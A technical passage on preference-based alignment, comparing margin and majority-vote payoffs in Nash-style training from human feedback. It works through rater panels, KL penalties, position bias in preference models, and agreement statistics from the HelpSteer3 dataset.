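An AI judge can have the same effect. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) train a policy by self-play, rewarding each sample according to how many of the policy's other samples it beats. They mention that a prompted language model can do the comparing. Suppose such a judge gives a probability of 0.7 to the answer "the first response is better". If the developer samples the judge's answer, the payoff averages 0.7, but if the developer always takes the most likely answer, the payoff is 1, so the decoding setting changes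 the game. Neither number represents the share of people who prefer the first response, unless someone has fitted the judge to human choices. Munos and colleagues do this by training a prompted model on human comparisons.

Averaging over opponents can make a sign game look like a margin game. Swamy and colleagues compare each new sample with a stored queue of earlier ones, typically 10 to 100. If the judge always gives the same verdict on a pair, a response that beats 14 of 20 stored samples has a win rate of 0.7, which looks like a preference probability. But every entry in the payoff table is still 0 or 1, because the averaging is over opponents, not raters.

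The experiments of Swamy and colleagues use both margin and sign payoffs. In one experiment, three groups with different rankings make up varying shares of a population, and the payoffs are margins. Self-play came very close to the exact solution, while training with a reward model typically settled on a single option. In simulated control tasks, the payoff is +1 if one run earns a higher true reward than the other and −1 if it earns a lower one, however small the difference. Another test flips each result with some probability ε below one half. On average, this multiplies every payoff by 1 − 2ε, so all wins still count equally and the game is still the sign game.

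Evaluations also commonly compare reward scores. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, count a win whenever a reward model scores one response more than a millionth of a point above another. On one set of 400 prompts, the method γ-PO won 47 per cent of its comparisons with ordinary direct preference optimisation, yet its average score was slightly higher. Both differences were within sampling error, but the example shows how a method can have the higher average score and still win fewer than half of its comparisons.

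Scores from a single reward model can't form a cycle, so in the absence of a penalty both games choose the response with the highest score. With several raters, it matters whether the pipeline compares first or averages first. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three people score three responses:

| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
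| y2 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| y3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

If each person compares the responses separately, y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, each by two to one. If the developer averages the scores first, every comparison is a tie, so the resulting game has no cycle.

### Panels of k raters

Many labels come from a small panel rather than a single rater or the whole population. Suppose k randomly drawn raters vote on each pair, with k odd, and the dataset records only the winner. A preference model fitted to these labels estimates the chance that most of the panel prefers y to y'. If p is P(y over y'), this chance is the sum of C(k, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(k − j) over every j greater than k/2, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j raters out of k. For three raters this is 3p² − 2p³, so a 60 per cent majority has a payoff of 0.648.

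With one rater, the payoff is p, which gives the margin game. As the number of raters k grows, the payoff approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it, so the game approaches the sign game.

The 100-rater example shows how quickly this happens. There, 97 per cent prefer a to b, 51 per cent prefer b to c, and 52 per cent prefer c to a. The payoffs in the two directions still sum to 1, so the rule for three-response cycles applies to the new margins. With three raters, the margins of 0.94, 0.02 and 0.04 become 0.9947, 0.0300 and 0.0600. The probability of c is therefore 0.9947 / (0.9947 + 0.0300 + 0.0600), or about 0.92. The same calculation for other panels, treating the raters as independent draws from a large population with these proportions, gives:

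| Raters per pair | Payoff of b over c | Payoff of c over a | Probabilities of a, b and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.03, 0.06, 0.92 |
| 17 | 0.533 | 0.566 | 0.06, 0.11, 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.580 | 0.657 | 0.11, 0.21, 0.68 |
| 1,001 | 0.737 | 0.897 | 0.21, 0.35, 0.44 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

Taking the majority vote of three raters makes small margins about one and a half times as large. For a larger panel of k raters, the factor is roughly 0.8√k, so turning a 51 per cent majority into a near-certain win takes thousands of raters. In this example, the majority vote of three or five people still sets up a game close to the margin game, while a fixed judge or a comparison of scores gives win probabilities of 0 and 1 directly.

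Some ways of combining votes do not have this effect. If the dataset records the share of the panel that preferred y, the average payoff is still p, whatever the size of the panel. Using two raters and settling disagreements by coin toss also gives p, since p² + p(1 − p) = p. Discarding disagreements has a larger effect than taking a majority vote. If the developer keeps only the pairs on which all k raters agree, the odds in favour of y become (p/(1 − p))^k, so the log-odds are k times as large. With three raters, this lowers c's probability to about 0.85, compared with 0.92 under a simple majority.

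A preference model can identify every majority correctly and still estimate P poorly. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) solve the game at inference time over a sample of candidate responses, without further training. Their guarantee for the resulting policy weakens as the typical error in the estimated preference probabilities grows. A model that identifies every majority but outputs only 0 or 1 has an error of 0.49 on a pair that splits 51 to 49, so the guarantee may be almost useless for a policy computed from its estimates.

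### What the penalty changes

Nash training usually adds a penalty for departing from the reference policy, and this penalty makes the two games differ even when there is a Condorcet winner. For a trained policy π and a reference policy ref, the penalty is a weight τ times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π.

Let u(y) be the average payoff of y against the opponent. Moving a little probability from y' to y changes the average payoff in proportion to u(y) − u(y'). It changes the penalty in proportion to τ times the difference between log(π(y)/ref(y)) and log(π(y')/ref(y')). At the best policy these two effects cancel for every pair of responses, so

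π(y) is proportional to ref(y) · exp(u(y)/τ).

In equilibrium the opponent also plays π, so u depends on π and the formula describes a fixed point that training has to find. Munos and colleagues prove that this fixed point is unique. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) lists four algorithms that target it: Nash-MD, IPO-MD, MPO and EGPO.

Suppose there are only two responses, x and y, and a share p of raters prefers x. Against an opponent who plays x, x scores 1/2 and y scores 1 − p; against one who plays y, x scores p and y scores 1/2. In both cases x scores p − 1/2 more than y, so solving the formula gives odds of x over y equal to the reference odds multiplied by exp((p − 1/2)/τ).

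Suppose a 51 per cent majority prefers x, the reference policy is uniform and τ = 0.1. With preference probabilities as payoffs, the multiplier is exp(0.1) and the policy plays x with probability 0.525. With payoffs of 0 and 1, the multiplier is exp(5) and the probability is 0.993. Without the penalty, the policy would always play x in both games. With the τ of 0.008 that Munos and colleagues used, the probability is 0.78 in the first game and practically 1 in the second.

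The reference policy can widen the gap. If it plays x only 1 per cent of the time and τ is 0.1, the trained policy plays x about 1.1 per cent of the time with probability payoffs and 60 per cent of the time with 0/1 payoffs.

Switching to 0/1 payoffs has the same effect as dividing τ by 50 for the 51 per cent majority and by about 1.06 for a 97 per cent majority. A developer who changes the labels therefore can't undo the effect by choosing a new τ, because the right correction differs from pair to pair. A new τ can correct for a change of units between preference probabilities and margins. Differences between margins are twice as large, so with a penalty the two give the same policy only if τ is twice as large for margins.

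In a cycle, the penalty can matter more than the choice of game. For the 100-rater example with a uniform reference policy, the fixed points are:

| Penalty weight τ | Probability payoffs: a, b and c | 0/1 payoffs: a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2%, 4%, 94% | 1/3 each |
| 0.008 | 10%, 1%, 89% | 1/3 each |
| 0.1 | 48%, 5%, 47% | 1/3 each |

Without a penalty, the margin policy plays c 47 times as often as a, although c's lead over a is only 4 votes in 100. When τ is 0.1, the penalty outweighs most of the gain from favouring c, so the policy stays close to the reference on these two options and plays them almost equally often. The landslide for a over b is large enough to overcome the penalty, so the policy almost never plays b. The policy can now be beaten, but it still wins about 49 per cent of the time against its strongest opponent. The penalty therefore removes much of the basis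 for the objection that the margin policy makes too much of small differences, and a strong enough penalty also restores monotonicity.

Another consequence is that, in either game, the trained policy gives a positive, though often tiny, probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, including responses outside the Smith set.

Some pipelines set up neither game, because the opponent never changes. In an extreme setting of the method from Munos and colleagues, the opponent is always the reference policy. Against a uniform reference policy in the 100-rater example, a averages 65 per cent, c 50 per cent and b 35 per cent. Training with preference probabilities and a light penalty would favour a, which the margin policy hardly plays. With 0/1 payoffs, all three responses average one half, so the policy would stay uniform. When Munos and colleagues tested summarisation models,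 with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge, the model trained against a fixed opponent lost to every other preference-trained model. The best results came from training against a blend of the current policy and a smaller portion of the reference policy.

### Preference models that contradict themselves

If a preference model takes two responses in order, its outputs for the two orders may not sum to 1. The theory of Munos and colleagues assumes that they do, and Horwitz and colleagues note that the fixed-point formula also relies on this. However, the preference model in Munos and colleagues' experiments takes a prompt that lists Summary 1 and Summary 2, then converts a single number into a probability, a design that does not force the two orders to agree. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use, including this one, do not guarantee consistency, so the trained policy may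 play responses from outside the Smith set.

Inconsistency can even move the policy away from a Condorcet winner. Suppose 51 per cent of raters prefer x to y, and the preference model adds 0.05 for whichever response comes first, which is always the one from the policy in training. If the model also outputs 0.55 when it compares a response with itself, every payoff is too high by the same amount and the solution does not change. But if the developer sets these self-comparisons to exactly 0.5, x scores 0.56 against y and y scores 0.54 against x. Each response then scores higher against the other than against itself, so the policy in training gains by choosing a different response from its opponent's. The optimal policy plays x only 40 per cent of the time. The game violates Shi and colleagues' condition for choosing a Condorcet winner, which is that every loss must score less than a tie.

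A simple fix, which Hosseini and colleagues use, is to query each pair once, set the reverse payoff to 1 minus the result and set self-comparisons to 1/2. The payoffs are then consistent, but they may still be wrong. If y is shown first, the biased model outputs 0.49 + 0.05 = 0.54 for y, and y appears to have the majority. Querying both orders and averaging takes twice as many queries but removes a constant bias. In this example the average is (0.56 + 1 − 0.54)/2 = 0.51. If a fixed judge picks the first response in both orders, averaging gives a tie.

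### Strength, agreement and confidence

A pipeline can produce payoffs strictly between 0 and 1 without using margins. Suppose a developer fits a preference model to majority votes, and the model can't tell certain pairs apart. If the majority prefers the first response in 70 per cent of those pairs, the model will output 0.7 for all of them. That 0.7 is the model's confidence that the majority prefers the first response, not the size of the majority.

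How strongly a rater feels is a separate quantity, though it can affect the preference probability indirectly. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) gives an example with three agents. One agent, with a quarter of the total influence, strongly prefers the first of two responses, with a reward difference of 6. The other two share the remaining influence and mildly prefer the second, with a difference of 1. Weighted by influence, the reward differences total 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 for the first response and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for the second, so the first wins. In pairwise comparisons, however, even an agent with a very strong preference can at most pick its favourite every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the strong agent picks the first response with probability 0.998, and each mild agent picks the second with probability 0.73. Weighted by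 influence, the second response wins about 55 per cent of the time.

If the mild agents always picked their favourite, the figure would be 75 per cent. So the margin game can reflect intensity when people with weak preferences choose inconsistently. A vote of the whole population removes this effect, since it gives the mild agents' favourite a payoff of 1 whether or not they choose consistently.

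Some datasets record intensity directly. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, annotators say which of two responses is better and rate the strength of their preference from 1 to 3. Averaging these ratings mixes the strength of preferences with the number of annotators on each side, so the average is not a majority margin. For example, the average signed strength is 1 when three annotators all slightly prefer y, and also when two strongly prefer y and one strongly prefers y', although the vote is unanimous in the first case and two to one in the second.

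Khorasani and colleagues measured how well preference strength predicts agreement in HelpSteer3. They held out one annotator's judgment at a time, kept only the cases where all the others (at least two) preferred the same response, and checked whether the held-out annotator preferred it too. The held-out annotator agreed in 96.35 per cent of 3,236 cases when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and in all 3,929 cases when it was higher. The gap between the weakest and strongest groups was 3.65 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.98 to 4.32.

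Khorasani and colleagues conclude that strength labels are useful, but that the audit does not show that they are calibrated probabilities or that the steps from 1 to 2 to 3 are equal. Agreement of 96.35 per cent corresponds to a margin of about 0.93, and full agreement to a margin of 1, but if a developer used the strengths as payoffs, a weak preference would count for only a third as much as a strong one. The audit covers only cases where the other annotators already agreed, so these margins are probably higher than those for the whole dataset.

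Even so, the annotators seem to have disagreed very little. The audit's 7,165 cases came from 2,467 pairs, and the held-out annotator disagreed in 118 of those cases. These totals are exactly what three judgments per pair would give, with 2,349 pairs unanimous and 118 split two to one. Two annotators of the same pair would then have disagreed only about 3 per cent of the time. If that is typical of raters, most margins are already close to 1, and it makes little difference whether the labels come from one annotator or from a majority. The figure could be misleading if someone removed outlying judgments before the data was released.

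Khorasani and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3's combined label for each pair, without the individual judgments, and dropped ties. A preference model fitted to the same labels would estimate a panel's verdict rather than a random rater's choice. The data also contain almost no evidence about cycles. Of the 22,756 prompts in the training set, 22,112 had only one distinct pair of responses, and the compared pairs formed a closed loop for only one prompt. In HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the same series, none of the 6,765 prompts had such a loop. If a preference model trained on these datasets produces cyclic payoffs, the cycles will almost always come from how it generalises between prompts rather than from recorded votes.
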